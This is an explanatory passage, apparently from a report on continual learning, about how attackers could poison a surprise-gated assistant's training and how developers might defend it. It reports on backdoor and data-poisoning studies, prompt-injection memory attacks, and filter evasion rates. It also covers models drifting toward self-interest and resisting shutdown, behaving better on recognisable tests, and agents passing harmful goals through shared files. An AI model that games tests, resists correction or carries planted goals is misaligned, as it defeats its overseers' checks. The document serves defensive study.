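Harmful material isn't necessarily novel, but an attacker can sometimes make it so. Whether poison is selected depends on both the selector and what the poison teaches. The difficulty score enriched one kind of poison sixfold and rejected another completely. The sixfold enrichment depended on tailoring, without which the same kind of poison was enriched only 1.21 times.

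Ren and colleagues report that rewriting an example to raise its score with the selector tends to weaken its harmful content. Their attacker overcame this, but it could score its drafts with the selector or a close copy, so the results above don't show what an attacker could do without that feedback. Using a larger scoring model did not provide protection. The enrichment of false facts rose from 2.84 to 7.04 as the scoring model grew.

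Screening for quality is only a partial defence. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that screening removed many openly harmful examples, but some of those it kept still weakened a model's refusals. They then tailored harmful examples to score well and keep their effect. The selector kept more than 90 per cent of these examples while keeping only 10 per cent of the data overall, so they were over nine times as common in the selected data as in the original. The resulting models scored between 3.30 and 4.01 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

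A surprise gate might not offer even this partial protection. Some quality filters discard text to which a language model assigns very low probability, while a surprise gate would select it.

### Poisoning through user feedback

A supplier of training data writes whole examples, but a user of a chat assistant normally writes only one side of the conversation. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a user could still teach a model something false. The attacker wrote prompts and gave the model's answers a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on the feedback. The training set had 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. The study used no surprise gate, so all the poisoned examples entered training.

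One set of examples rewarded the model for saying that an invented animal was real. In multiple-choice tests, the rate at which the model chose the false claim rose from 5 per cent to between 51 and 65 per cent, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts. A similar attack involving financial news raised the rate at which it chose false headlines from 34 to 80.7 per cent. The model's general ability barely changed.

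When the model had to answer open questions in its own words, however, it went back to what it had known before about both the animal and the news. This was still true with 5,000 examples, 40 per cent of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16 per cent of the time. The model learned to write insecure code much more easily, doing so in 60 per cent of open-ended answers after the standard 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact that contradicts what it knows.

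A surprise gate might block this attack in its present form, though nobody has tested that. The attack works by getting the model to give the false answer some of the time, so that the feedback can reinforce it. If a 20-token answer has a probability of one half, its total surprisal is 0.69 nats, or only about 0.03 per token. An answer this unsurprising would not pass the gate unless something else in the conversation raised the average.

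Attackers have also poisoned agents' stored memories, including all five memory systems tested in *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) and the selective memories studied in *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

### How many poisoned items are enough?

A small number of poisoned documents can change a model's behaviour even when nearly all of its training text is clean. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, and included documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough to teach the behaviour, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text, which included more than 20 times as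 much clean text as the smallest models'.

During fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues taught a model to obey harmful requests that contained certain words, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Hillel and colleagues found the same pattern with false headlines. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time.

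If the number of poisoned conversations matters more than their share of the training data, the danger of a surprise gate depends on what it replaces. An assistant that trained on all 10,000 conversations would already learn from every poisoned one, so adding a gate would raise their share but not their number. If the assistant had instead trained on a random 500, it would have seen only one in 20 of the poisoned conversations on average, so a gate could raise their number up to 20-fold.

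Suppose an attacker sends 25 conversations a day and needs 250 of them to enter training. This takes ten days if the gate selects them all, but would take about 200 days if one conversation in 20 were selected at random. The figure of 250 is illustrative, since Souly and colleagues measured it for one simple behaviour in models trained from scratch.

More complicated behaviour may need far more poisoned documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make a computer-using agent run a harmful command when it encountered a trigger. They poisoned about 500,000 documents, or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, and then put the model through several stages of clean training. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test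 prompts. When the trigger was a string of rare characters, it did so for 10.5 per cent. With the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate was 1.4 per cent in a single training run, compared with zero when the trigger was absent.

The evidence is mixed on whether the effects of poisoning survive further training. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened one of their attacks, and that their attacks on models trained from scratch didn't survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The agent's harmful behaviour did survive such training. The models, the behaviours taught and the amounts of poison all differed, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results. If a model keeps learning after deployment, an attacker can also keep sending poisoned items as the effect fades.

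How the poison was written had a large effect on whether it survived. Hu and colleagues wrote some of the documents as ordinary prose that stated the harmful rule, and others as conspicuous examples of an agent following it. With the file path as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7 per cent of prompts when the poison was prose and 3.2 per cent when it was examples. Much of the text in the 250 documents that taught gibberish was random. A surprise gate would readily select that text, but it taught only a very simple lesson. The prose taught a more dangerous one and might not have been surprising enough to pass. Neither study measured surprisal, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

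### Would it work on a surprise-gated assistant?

Selection is probably the easiest condition to meet. Surprisal depends directly on the text, much of which the attacker writes, whereas an image classifier's uncertainty depends on exactly where it draws the line between classes, which differs from model to model. Any model that has learned English should assign low probability to a string of random characters, so an attacker may not need the assistant's weights to produce a high score. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested whether text with high surprisal for one language model also has high surprisal for another. The attacker also wouldn't see the scores or the night's cut-off, which depends on everyone else's conversations.

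The effect is much harder to control. If random characters account for two-thirds of the total surprisal in a poisoned conversation, two-thirds of the error that training tries to reduce is unrelated to the attacker's lesson. The assistant may also associate the lesson with the strange text around it. In the experiments on conditional misalignment described earlier, bad behaviour often appeared only when a question resembled the bad examples. That might suit an attacker who wants a hidden trigger, but adding random characters would be a poor way to change how the assistant treats everyone.

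If the assistant learns to predict whole conversations, an attacker can put the chosen material directly in their own messages. If it learns only from its own replies, the attacker must first get it to produce that material. Replies the assistant gives readily have low surprisal, while an out-of-character reply would have higher surprisal but be harder to obtain.

A successful attack could also make the next one harder, because the poisoned material would become less surprising as the assistant learned it. The attacker would need new ways to make the material surprising while still teaching the same thing. A relative gate would give less protection than a fixed threshold, because it always admits 500 interactions, even if few are very surprising.

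Sabotage avoids most of these difficulties. An attacker who only wants to stop the assistant from learning anything useful doesn't need a lesson, a trigger or access to the weights. If 500 conversations of random text, 5 per cent of the day's traffic, outscored all the others, they would fill every training place that night. The assistant might learn little from them, and it would learn nothing from the other 9,500 conversations.

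## Can a different selection rule reduce the risk?

The assistant's gate is easy to exploit because a single ranking determines which conversations fill all 500 places. A developer could keep using surprise but fill some places at random, cap the scores, limit what any one source contributes, or discard the most extreme conversations. Each change stops some attacks but also prevents some learning.

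Suppose that 100 of a day's 10,000 conversations are hostile, that they come from ten accounts, and that they rank highest for surprise. Just below them are 100 genuine conversations about rare events, each from a different user, which the assistant ought to learn from. On average, different rules would give these results:

| Rule for the 500 places | Hostile conversations admitted | Hostile share of training | Genuine rare conversations admitted |
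|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 most surprising | 100 | 20% | 100 |
| 250 most surprising, 250 at random | 100 | 20% | 100 |
| 50 most surprising, 450 at random | 52 | 10.5% | 5 |
| 500 at random | 5 | 1% | 5 |
| 500 at random from the 1,000 most surprising | 50 | 10% | 50 |
| Most surprising, one place per account | 10 | 2% | 100 |
| Discard the top 100, take the next 500 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| Discard the top 200, take the next 500 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

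The account limit and the first discard rule look best only because the attacker in the example has few accounts and the highest scores.

### Random places

Filling half the places at random doesn't keep out a single hostile conversation, because the other 250 places have room for all 100. If $h$ hostile conversations rank highest and $s$ places go to surprise, the expected number admitted is

$$\min(h,s) + (500-s)\,\frac{h-\min(h,s)}{10{,}000-s}$$

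If 50 places are reserved for surprising conversations, hostile conversations fill all of them, and about two more hostile ones get in by random selection. Only about five of the genuine rare conversations get in, all by random selection, because no surprise places are left.

Random places are more useful against sabotage. If half the places are random, the 500 gibberish conversations that would fill the original gate take only about 256 places, and the assistant can still learn from the other 244.

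Selecting at random instead of by surprise may do little harm to ordinary learning. In the closest comparisons by Hazard and colleagues, random and surprise buffers with the same quotas were usually within about two points of each other in accuracy. But average accuracy can hide a loss on rare cases, which are the main reason to have a surprise gate.

A developer could instead draw a random sample first and then rank only that sample by surprise. A sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about ten hostile ones and ten genuine rare ones, and all of them would rank in the top 500. Random sampling can't separate the two groups when they are equally common. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) proves that sampling first can keep enough rare examples while avoiding outliers altogether, but in its worked example the rare examples outnumber the outliers by about 4,600 to one.

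### Choosing the criterion at random

Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, tested a defence that switches unpredictably between criteria for choosing examples. They used active learning with a simple classifier that separates two groups with a straight boundary, first on artificial data and then on handwritten fives and sixes. The classifier started with ten labelled examples and picked one more at a time. Before each pick, the attacker added the example that seemed least useful to learn from among those exactly on the current boundary, where the classifier was least certain. The labels were always honest.

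The researchers compared three criteria and several mixtures:

- **Uncertainty** picks the example nearest the boundary.
- **Expected utility** estimates how confident the classifier would become about all its data after learning each example, averaged over the labels the example might have.
- **Random choice** ignores the scores.
- **The mixtures** use expected utility or random choice with a fixed probability, and uncertainty the rest of the time.

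On the digits, choosing examples by uncertainty trained the model best without an attack and worst with one, because it selected the attacker's example every time. Random choice still worked under attack but trained the model less well without one. Choosing by expected utility improved the model fastest at first, but it drew too many examples from one class and led to a worse decision boundary. Mixing expected utility with uncertainty avoided most of the problems of each. Under attack, the model improved quickly and steadily with the mixture that used expected utility three-quarters of the time. Without an attack, all the mixtures did about equally well.

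This is good evidence that selection rules can be mixed with little loss, though it comes from ten trials on small problems. The result also depends on picking one example at a time. If the assistant tossed a coin for each of its 500 places, surprise would still decide about 250 of them, and all 100 hostile conversations would get in. If it instead tossed one coin each night to choose a rule for every place, the average number of hostile conversations would fall to about 52, but the average number of genuine rare conversations would fall too. All 100 hostile conversations would still get in on nights when the coin chose surprise.

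For randomising or combining selection rules to help, the rules must also score the attacker's items differently. Zhi and colleagues suggest both approaches but didn't test them. In their attack, the least-confidence rule also selected images tuned to have high entropy, though the margin rule selected far fewer. Alternating between entropy and least confidence would therefore have given almost no protection.

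### Limits on priority

A cap makes every score above a certain level count the same. This helps most when the system draws items in proportion to their scores. Suppose the 100 hostile conversations have an average surprisal of 10 and all the others have 2. The hostile ones would make up 4.8 per cent of the draws without a cap and 1.5 per cent with a cap of 3. The original Atari system clipped its errors in much the same way.

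With the assistant's gate, a cap on surprise matters only if more conversations reach it than there are places. If the 1,000 most surprising conversations all reach the cap and the assistant picks 500 of them at random, about half the hostile ones and half the genuine ones get in. An attacker then gains nothing by making conversations stranger once they reach the cap, but can still gain by sending more of them.

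Another kind of limit lowers an item's priority after the system has used it. Hazard and colleagues tried updating a stored text's score each time the model replayed it, so that texts the model had learned became easier to replace. Accuracy was 71.4 per cent, compared with 72.1 to 73.1 per cent for versions that kept the original scores. Under this rule, the system would replace both poisoned and useful items sooner.

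### Quotas and fake accounts

A quota limits how many places one source can take, however surprising its conversations are. If each account can take one place, an attacker with ten accounts gets ten places, but an attacker with 100 accounts gets 100, and the quota has no effect. How well the quota works depends on how hard it is to open an account. A free account needs only an email address, so the quota might delay an attacker by an afternoon. Requiring a payment card or several months of normal use would make the attack harder, but it would also exclude some honest people.

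The rule also depends on telling users apart. A hospital whose staff share one account would get only one place, even if ten nurses reported ten different problems. People who use the assistant without logging in have no account. A developer could group them by network address or writing style, but that would require tracking users more closely and would sometimes group strangers together.

Quotas by topic don't require identifying users. Suppose the assistant sorts conversations into 50 topics and gives each topic ten places. If 100 hostile conversations all concern one medicine, only ten get in, but if the attacker spreads them evenly, two to a topic, all 100 get in. Conversations about a real disease outbreak would also get only ten places, and hostile conversations on the same topic could take all of them. A classifier would have to assign the topics, and an attacker could try to mislead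 it.

CONCERT, a defence by Ren and colleagues, uses information about sources differently. It starts by testing whether the selector has chosen a supplier's examples more often than chance would explain. If an account sends ten conversations and the assistant's gate selects all ten, the probability that this is chance is less than one in a trillion. The test would catch all ten hostile accounts in the example. But if the attacker sends one conversation from each of 100 accounts, no single account looks suspicious, because any one conversation has a 5 per cent chance of selection anyway. The test could also flag an honest user who always writes in Faroese, since it detects unusually frequent selection, not bad intent.

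### Discarding the extremes

Trimming, a method from robust statistics, removes the examples that fit worst. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) trained a model, kept the examples with the lowest loss, trained again on those, and repeated the process. This works because a network usually learns good examples before bad ones, so the bad ones have a higher loss early in training.

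They tested the method on images with a hidden watermark and a false label. After ordinary training, the classifier gave 96 to 98 per cent of watermarked test images the label the attacker wanted. When each round trained on only the 98 per cent of images with the lowest loss, that share fell to between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent, and accuracy on clean images stayed at about 90 per cent. The defence worked poorly unless the early rounds stopped before the network had time to learn the bad examples too.

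The developer also has to guess how much to remove. In a test on handwritten digits where only 30 per cent of the labels were right, accuracy was 80.9 per cent without trimming. Keeping a quarter of the data raised it to 84.5 per cent, but keeping only 15 per cent lowered it to 68.0 per cent.

The larger problem is that the method does the opposite of a surprise gate and can remove the rare truths that the gate exists to find. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) proves a guarantee for TRIM, a similar method for fitting numerical predictions. As long as most of the data is clean, the best trimmed fit works well on at least a minimum number of clean examples, whatever the attacker does. That minimum is the number of clean examples minus the number of poisoned ones. With 9,900 clean conversations and 100 poisoned ones, the guarantee covers 9,800 clean conversations. The 100 it leaves out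 could be exactly the 100 genuine rare ones.

Experiments show that this can happen. *Learning from Long-Tailed Noisy Data with Sample Selection and Balanced Loss* (2022) trained a classifier on images in which some classes were much rarer than others and some labels were wrong. Mislabelled images from a common class tended to have lower losses than correctly labelled images from a rare one, so a single cut-off would keep many mislabelled images and discard many correctly labelled rare ones. The paper instead separates correct from incorrect labels within each class. For the assistant, that would mean comparing a Welsh conversation only with other Welsh conversations, which again requires reliable groups.

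A filter for a robot's training data had a similar fault. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) examined an automatic filter that rejected images of construction workers whose body position was uncertain. By four indirect measures, kneeling or bending workers passed the filter at only 26 to 66 per cent of the rate of other workers. Nobody has checked the rejected images by hand, so the true gap is uncertain. But in simulated scenes, a detector missed more workers in these poses, so the filter was probably removing the examples a robot most needed. Agarwal and colleagues recommend checking samples of what a filter rejects as well as what it keeps.

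*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) offers a compromise. It starts from a method that concentrates on the examples a model handles worst, which is meant to help poorly served groups without identifying their members. On 5,049 records used to predict whether people would reoffend, this method did worse than ordinary training, even for the worst-served group, and its accuracy was unstable. When the researchers removed 1,000 records with the highest losses, the method worked well and became stable. When they then flipped a fifth of the remaining labels, the problems returned.

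DORO therefore discards the hardest examples in each batch and concentrates on the next hardest. It improved accuracy and stability on real data, provided it discarded at least as many examples as there were outliers. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) found a similar pattern in images, where the best training set left out about 500 of the examples with the highest error scores, and more when more labels were wrong. It warns against doing this without trusted data to check the result, because a high-scoring example may be the only one of its kind.

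Discarding the top 100 conversations and taking the next 500 applies this compromise to the assistant. The rule works perfectly for the example in the table, but an attacker could get around it by sending 200 hostile conversations, since it would discard only 100 of them, or by aiming for slightly lower scores. On a day without an attack, the rule would discard all 100 genuine rare conversations.

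### Requiring usefulness as well as surprise

A second score could measure how much the assistant would gain from learning from a conversation, in the spirit of gain and need. Expected utility resisted the attack in the experiment by Miller and colleagues, but their attacker chose the least useful examples and never tried to make them look useful. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) point out in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* that attackers who know about a defence have often beaten it by targeting it directly.

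Attackers can make harmful examples look useful. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, the attacker wrote many versions of each harmful example and submitted the one that the selector rated most valuable. When poison was 1 per cent of the pool, it made up almost 11 per cent of the selected data, a 10.78-fold enrichment.

CONCERT's second step keeps only examples that two dissimilar selectors both rank highly, because it is harder to satisfy two different scores than one. In tests on a model with 32 billion weights, this kept out all the insecure code, and the model no longer gave any insecure answers. For false facts, enrichment fell from 3.59 to 0.67 and the harm fell by 75 per cent, with no loss of general ability. The defence still worked when the attacker chose examples by their combined score under both selectors.

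Li and colleagues found that harmful examples tuned to one quality score were also more likely to survive selection by other scores, which is some reason for caution. This is compatible with CONCERT's result if the quality scores resembled one another more than CONCERT's selectors did. Surprise and usefulness might be different enough to avoid this problem, but nobody has tested that pair against an attacker.

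If the two scores are unrelated and the assistant selects only conversations that rank highly on both, it would have to accept the top 22 per cent on each to fill 500 places. Gibberish should score too low on usefulness to be selected. About 22 of the 100 hostile conversations would get in if they were no more or less useful than others, and all 100 would if they imitated usefulness well. The attacker would also need to reach only the top 22 per cent for surprise instead of the top 5 per cent, which leaves more freedom to write natural text that teaches the intended lesson.

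A usefulness score can also neglect rare cases. In the test by Mindermann and colleagues with 80 rarer kinds of object, selection by reducible loss chose somewhat fewer pictures of those objects than random selection did, apparently because the held-out data contained few examples of them. The same rule could overlook a true report of an unusual side effect for the same reason.

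## What can be checked after a memory is selected?

Every selection rule lets some bad items through, so a developer also needs safeguards that act later. Suppose a user tells the assistant in the running example that two common medicines are safe to take together, when the combination is dangerous, and the conversation is odd enough to be among the 500 selected that night. The developer could still stop the claim before training, limit its effect on the weights, or find and reverse the change afterwards.

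### Records of origin

The simplest check before training uses provenance, a record of where each item came from. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes memory systems that label each entry with its source, version, date and sensitivity. With labels like these, the developer could trust a verified pharmacist more than a new account and find everything a hostile account had contributed.

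A system can easily lose the record of where a memory came from when it rewrites what it stores. In one test that Lin and colleagues describe, a user made a claim in one session and the agent answered questions in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had. For example, "a user thinks these medicines are safe together" can become "these medicines are safe together". Training a memory into the model's weights loses the record altogether, because weights aren't labeled with their sources. For the assistant, the record therefore helps only before training, or later when someone traces the damage.

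Provenance also can't show whether a claim is true. The survey describes work by Karunanidhi in which plain false statements got past a content filter. Penalising untrusted sources more heavily could restore accuracy, but could also exclude correct information from them.

### What filters catch and miss

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested filters on 3,240 attempts to plant something in an agent's text memory, along with 2,997 harmless examples. The hostile text was in material that the agent read during a task, such as an email or a web page. Some of it openly told the agent to remember something, while the rest looked like an ordinary fact or a record of past work. The four filters were built to detect prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads. These are the results in per cent:

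| Filter | Attacks caught | Explicit attacks caught | Plausible-looking attacks caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.7 | 84.4 | 42.5 | 1.0 |
| CommandSans | 52.3 | 68.3 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| PIGuard | 38.3 | 51.7 | 18.3 | 0.3 |
| DataFilter | 23.0 | 28.9 | 10.7 | 53.3 |

If 100 of the assistant's 500 selected conversations were hostile and plausible, a filter as good as PromptArmor would miss more than half of the hostile ones and wrongly remove about four of the other 400. Adapting the filters to memory attacks helped little. PromptArmor's overall rate fell to 61.6 per cent, and PIGuard's rose only to 47.7 per cent. Dash and colleagues think the problem is structural, because a false claim that looks like a fact contains no suspicious instruction to detect.

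The agent's policy on what to store made a large difference. OpenClaw stored 8.3 per cent of the plausible false facts and Hermes stored 64.5 per cent, although both ran on the same language model. Hermes saves information much more freely, which helps with long tasks but makes it easier to poison. The assistant's developer could add a strict rule, such as never learning medical facts from a chat. The rule would block both the false claim about the two medicines and a true report of a new side effect.

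### Quarantine and outside checks

Quarantine keeps a suspicious item out of training until other evidence supports it. This resembles memory tagging in the brain. Dash and colleagues propose quarantining entries from untrusted sources but didn't test the proposal.

If the developer waits until three unrelated users report the same thing, the assistant learns more slowly. If one user a day notices a real side effect, the assistant can learn about it in about three days, but if one user a month does, it takes three months. An attacker with three accounts could meet the requirement in minutes, so the rule has the same weakness as quotas.

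Checking outside sources is better because an attacker can't usually edit them. A drug database would contradict the claim about the two medicines. But it wouldn't yet list a newly discovered side effect, so the developer should reject claims that the database contradicts and quarantine those it doesn't cover. People can also audit memories before the system makes them permanent, as in VerificAgent, a system that Lin and colleagues describe. At two minutes each, auditing 500 conversations a night would take almost 17 hours.

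Checking with a second model would be cheaper. In Autolearn's self-check, the model compared new claims only with what it had already learned. A second model would avoid that weakness, but two models trained on similar text may well have learned the same false claims. A-MemGuard, another defence in the survey, retrieves several related memories, reasons from each separately and treats disagreement as a warning. An attacker who planted several memories that agree might get around this.

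### Two ways to contain spillover

If the false claim passes these checks, the developer can still try to keep it from affecting unrelated answers. In the Google DeepMind study, a model that had learned an odd text about the colour vermilion began to describe sand and skin as vermilion. Sun and colleagues tested two remedies that reduced this spillover by roughly 50 to 95 per cent.

The first remedy is to rewrite the text so that it leads up to the surprising word gradually. One of the study's texts contains the false claim that ripe bananas are vermilion. A language model rewrote it to mention the usual yellow first, then describe a bright red-orange, and only then use the word "vermilion", which makes the word much easier to predict. If its probability rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, for example, its surprisal would fall from 9.2 to 2.3.

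The researchers rewrote the 48 texts that had caused the most spillover, four for each keyword. The median reduction in spillover was 75 per cent in PaLM 2, a Google model, and 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama. The models still learned the original texts. Ordinary paraphrasing reduced spillover less, as did adding sentences about what would follow if the text were true.

The second remedy cancels the largest changes to the weights. After 20 training steps, the researchers compared each weight with its starting value and kept only some of the changes:

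$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{start}} + m \odot (\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{start}})$$

Here $m$ is 0 for the 8 per cent of weights that changed most and 1 for the rest, and $\odot$ means that each change is multiplied by its own 0 or 1. In PaLM 2, this reduced spillover by a median of 96 per cent. The model still remembered the text and was no worse at predicting Wikipedia articles. Cancelling the top 4 per cent of changes reduced spillover only mildly. Keeping only the top 15 per cent preserved both the memory and the spillover. The researchers found the method by accident and don't know why it works.

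Neither remedy checks whether a text is true, so the assistant would still learn that the two medicines are safe together, though the lesson might affect fewer other answers. Rewriting could even help an attacker, because in the experiments on computer-using agents, poison written as ordinary prose survived later training much better than conspicuous examples did. The study didn't test whether the remedies protect a model's values or whether they work on many odd texts at once. When the assistant trains on 500 conversations together, the largest changes might come from lessons that many of them share, including useful ones.

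### Slow averaging

The slow averaging in SuRe could also serve as a safeguard, because it limits how quickly any lesson reaches users. At each step, the slow weights move half a per cent of the way towards the fast ones. Hazard and colleagues show that this makes the slow weights an average of recent fast weights, with an effective window of about 200 steps. They compare the averaging to a low-pass filter, which smooths out brief changes and lets lasting ones through.

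Suppose the assistant trains for ten steps a night, and an attack immediately shifts its fast weights by a fixed amount and holds them there. After $n$ steps, the share of that shift in the slow weights is

$$1 - 0.995^{n}$$

| Length of the attack | Training steps | Share of the shift that reaches the slow weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 night | 10 | 5% |
| 1 week | 70 | 30% |
| 20 nights | 200 | 63% |
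| 60 nights | 600 | 95% |

A burst of hostile conversations on one night therefore has little effect on what users see if later training soon reverses the change in the fast weights. If nothing reverses it, the slow weights eventually take on the same change. An attacker who sends a few conversations every night gets nearly the full effect within two months.

Slow averaging delays useful lessons as much as harmful ones. If a manufacturer recalls a medicine, the slow weights will have absorbed only about 5 per cent of the change after the first night. Hazard and colleagues tested only whether slow averaging reduces forgetting, not whether it protects against an attacker.

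### Testing against the released version

After each update, the developer can test whether the assistant's values have changed. The test should compare the new version with the released one, because gradual drift may look harmless from one night to the next. Suppose the assistant becomes 0.1 percentage points less likely to admit ignorance each night, and the test can detect a change of 3 points. Comparing each version with the previous night's would never detect the drift, but comparing it with the released version would detect it after about 30 nights. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also warns that drift may produce no detectable anomaly at any single step. It cites simulations by Lam and colleagues in which agents had changed significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that figure as a rough estimate.

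*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a test of this kind. The test has 30 questions about whether a model seeks extra power or resources and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified, each in six wordings, plus 35 harmful requests. Another AI model classifies the answers. To measure how much the results vary by chance, Kaplan compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. The difference was zero, and the test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

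Kaplan then trained two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Training on harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. A single score for all the questions would have hidden this, because the change was concentrated in particular traits.

One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. When it did, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until 90 per cent of the training advice was harmful. But measurements of its internal activity shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, and so did its answers when Kaplan turned reasoning off. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still seemed to hide some of the drift. A developer who tests the assistant only with reasoning on could miss a change that appears when someone turns it off to save money.

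The 395 test prompts are few enough to use every night, but a nightly test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm would give about 18 false alarms a year. The questions are also recognisable as tests, so a model might behave better on them than in real conversations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that a deployed learner may learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. A surprise gate could make this more likely if it selected test questions for being unusual, so the developer should keep the test questions out of training.

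In the best example from a working product, Jackson and colleagues describe how monitoring caught a change in the behaviour of Cursor's coding model. The model received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This would have sharply reduced how often it edited code, so they changed the reward. Such a change is easier to notice than a loss of honesty, because the company can count edits.

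### Renewed training and limits on change

If tests find drift, the developer can retrain the model on good conduct or include such training in every update. Nobody seems to have tested daily character training on a deployed model that keeps learning. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It tests mixing good examples into training data that would otherwise make a model misbehave broadly.

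Which good examples they added made a difference. Random ones gave only moderate protection and made the model's answers less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results by choosing examples that a misaligned model found much more surprising than an aligned one. For each answer they calculated

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

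where $L$ is the average surprisal of the answer, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ stops answers that the aligned model predicts almost perfectly from dominating. Ignoring that constant, an answer with a surprisal of 1.0 for the aligned model and 1.5 for the misaligned one scores 0.5, while an answer at 1.0 and 1.1 scores only 0.1. They also had to remove refusals, which otherwise crowded the top of the list and made the model less coherent on ordinary questions. A developer could use this score to bring back the routine good conduct that a surprise gate leaves out.

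They also tested a limit on change, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{training}} + \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

The second term is a penalty that measures how far the word probabilities of the updated model $\theta$ have moved from those of the original model $\theta_0$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty was quite effective against broad misalignment, but it also interfered with learning an artificial arithmetic task that required very different behaviour from the original model's. The paper cites other work where misalignment spread after only a little training without the penalty, so a developer would probably have to apply it to every update.

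Anchoring the assistant to its released version can also preserve that version's mistakes. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, points out that the standard for desirable behaviour shifts as laws, norms and known failures change. If the developer deliberately changes how the assistant handles medical questions, the anchor has to be updated and tested too.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes formally requiring a limit like this, with a new safety evaluation whenever a model differs too much from the version evaluators tested. It also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the model learned and separating the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

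### Undoing the damage

Rollback restores an earlier version of the assistant. Suppose the assistant learns the false claim about the medicines on night 40, and the developer discovers it after the update on night 70. Restoring the weights from night 39 removes the claim, but also everything else the assistant has learned from the 15,500 conversations since then. The developer could retrain on those conversations without the bad ones, but only if it had stored them all and could work out which were bad. Some users may also have asked for their conversations to be deleted, and Lin and colleagues stress that a rollback must respect such requests. A rollback also can't undo advice the assistant has already given.

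*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests withholding each update until a monitor has approved the output the model would learn from. This would prevent some rollbacks, but only those caused by problems the monitor could recognise immediately.

Deleting a text memory can leave its content in place elsewhere, because agents keep copying and summarising what they store. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues planted one hostile instruction and followed it through five memory systems. In 18 to 40 per cent of the later sessions where the instruction resurfaced, depending on the system, at least one of the memories containing it was a later copy or rewrite. When the researchers tuned the instruction to each system, the figure rose to between 37 and 63 per cent.

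One solution is to record which source each memory came from, so that deleting a source also deletes the memories derived from it. Lin and colleagues describe a system called LinEra that does this. How much it deletes depends on how much of the conversation each summary covers. When each summary covered a whole session, forgetting 1 per cent of the conversation erased 73 per cent of the derived memories, and a score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When each summary covered four turns, forgetting the same amount erased 3.8 per cent, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. Smaller memories are therefore much easier to repair, but the assistant's nightly update is more like one very large summary, since it combines 500 conversations in a single set of weights.

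### Is text safer than weights?

Most of these checks are easier when the memory is stored as text, because a person or a filter can read the sentence about the two medicines and correct it. If the memory is stored in the model's weights, the developer has to examine the model's answers or internal activity to infer what it learned.

But people can overlook a plausible falsehood even when they can read it, and the results for Hermes show how easily such a falsehood can enter a text memory. Text is also easy to copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that if everything an agent has learned is in ordinary files, the agent could start new copies of itself with the same goals without stealing any weights. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and then switched off their memory feature. Some agents passed the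 goals on to later agents through shared files instead.

A developer can reduce this danger by restricting which agents can read and write each file, but the restriction has to cover every place an agent can leave text. The essay still favours text overall, on the grounds that harmful values are more dangerous when they spread through a shared memory that nobody can read.
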